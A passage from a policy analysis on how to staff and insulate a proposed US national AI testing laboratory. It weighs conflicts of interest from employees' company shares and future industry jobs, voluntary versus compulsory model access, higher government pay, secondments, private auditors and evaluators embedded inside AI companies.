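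The energy laboratories are also working more closely with AI companies. According to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, the Trump administration has formally encouraged this. Such partnerships could give government scientists experience with frontier models before anyone builds NAIL. But a laboratory that needs a company's model for its physics research may hesitate to publish test results that would embarrass the company.

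### Shares, job changes and voluntary access

Many people who know how to build frontier models own shares in the companies that employed them. If a researcher at NAIL had $2 million in a former employer's shares and a bad test result reduced their value by 10%, she would lose $200,000, more than a year's pay for almost any federal employee. Barring her from testing that company's models would solve only part of the problem, because bad results for a competitor could raise the value of her shares.

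A federal criminal law generally forbids government employees to work on matters that affect their own financial interests. It does not apply to a contractor's employees, so NAIL could hire shareholders more easily than CAISSI could. Commerce could write a similar rule into the operating contract. The simplest rule would require researchers to sell their AI shares before they tested any frontier model, as Ian Hogarth did after joining AISI. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so recruits might have to start on other research.

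The prospect of a job in industry is another source of bias. A researcher who hopes to join a company later may not want a reputation for finding fault with its products. A waiting period before testers could take jobs at AI companies would help, but it would also deter people who see government work as a short break from industry. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the waiting period only to companies whose models the person had tested.

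The Trump administration removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director within days, reportedly over his work for Anthropic. NAIL's operator would choose most of its own staff, which might protect some of them from similar removals. Commerce would still control the budget and could object to the director.

None of these proposals helps if companies refuse access. An FFRDC has no more legal power over them than CAISSI has. Executive Order 14409 also relies on voluntary cooperation, so existing FFRDCs working under it would see only what developers chose to provide. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the ATOMIC Act are the main American proposals that directly address this weakness. Congress could combine compulsory access with any of the laboratories, which would probably improve their tests more than changing who employs the testers.

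### A better-paid government unit

Congress could raise pay at CAISI without creating an FFRDC. Even the $228,000 maximum for senior scientific posts is less than a quarter of the federation's figure for senior researchers, but AISI's experience suggests the government could still hire a useful number of people. Raising pay would avoid the 17-month set-up and could put new staff to work on tests already under way.

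At least one company also supports this option. By August 2026, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money, according to the Associated Press. The company may prefer a competent centre to compulsory rules, but the extra money would be just as useful. The main drawback is political exposure, because the White House can directly replace a government unit's leaders and control what the unit publishes.

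### Borrowed staff

Secondments are faster still, but they are only a stopgap because borrowed staff would take their experience with them when they left. CAISSI would need enough permanent employees to learn from them. The Institute for Progress notes that other agencies can also buy evaluations from the centre, which would bring in money without a new appropriation.

Companies could also lend staff, who would know the most about frontier models. But a secondee who expected to return to OpenAI should not test OpenAI's models or see a competitor's secrets, so they could do little of the centre's core work.

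### Private auditors

Private organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, can set their own pay and start work without a government procurement. They can also compete with each other, which might lead to better tests. The main difficulty is that an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer it audits chooses it, pays it and can replace it next year.

The Federation of American Scientists prefers federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers' money. A government could make private auditors similarly independent by charging all large developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. It would still need technical staff to judge which auditors were good. Most private auditors also cannot work with classified information about weapons, at least not quickly.

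### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see much more than someone who receives a finished model. She could watch how a model changed during training and check whether the company was already using it internally. MIRI's reviewer was worried about this period of internal use. She would also gain some of the tacit knowledge that a separate laboratory would struggle to acquire.

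She could come to depend on the people she was watching, since the company would control her access to computers and meetings and might offer her a job. Federal officials at the Y-12 weapons plant similarly came to rely too heavily on the contractor's assurances.

A laboratory could reduce this risk by employing the evaluators itself and moving them between companies. Placing two or three people at each of five leading developers would require 10 to 15 evaluators, about a fifth to a quarter of the 56 people in the mixed $30 million budget. The others could design tests and check the evaluators' findings. Companies would have to trust evaluators not to reveal their secrets to competitors, so evaluators might need to spend some time at the laboratory before moving to another company.
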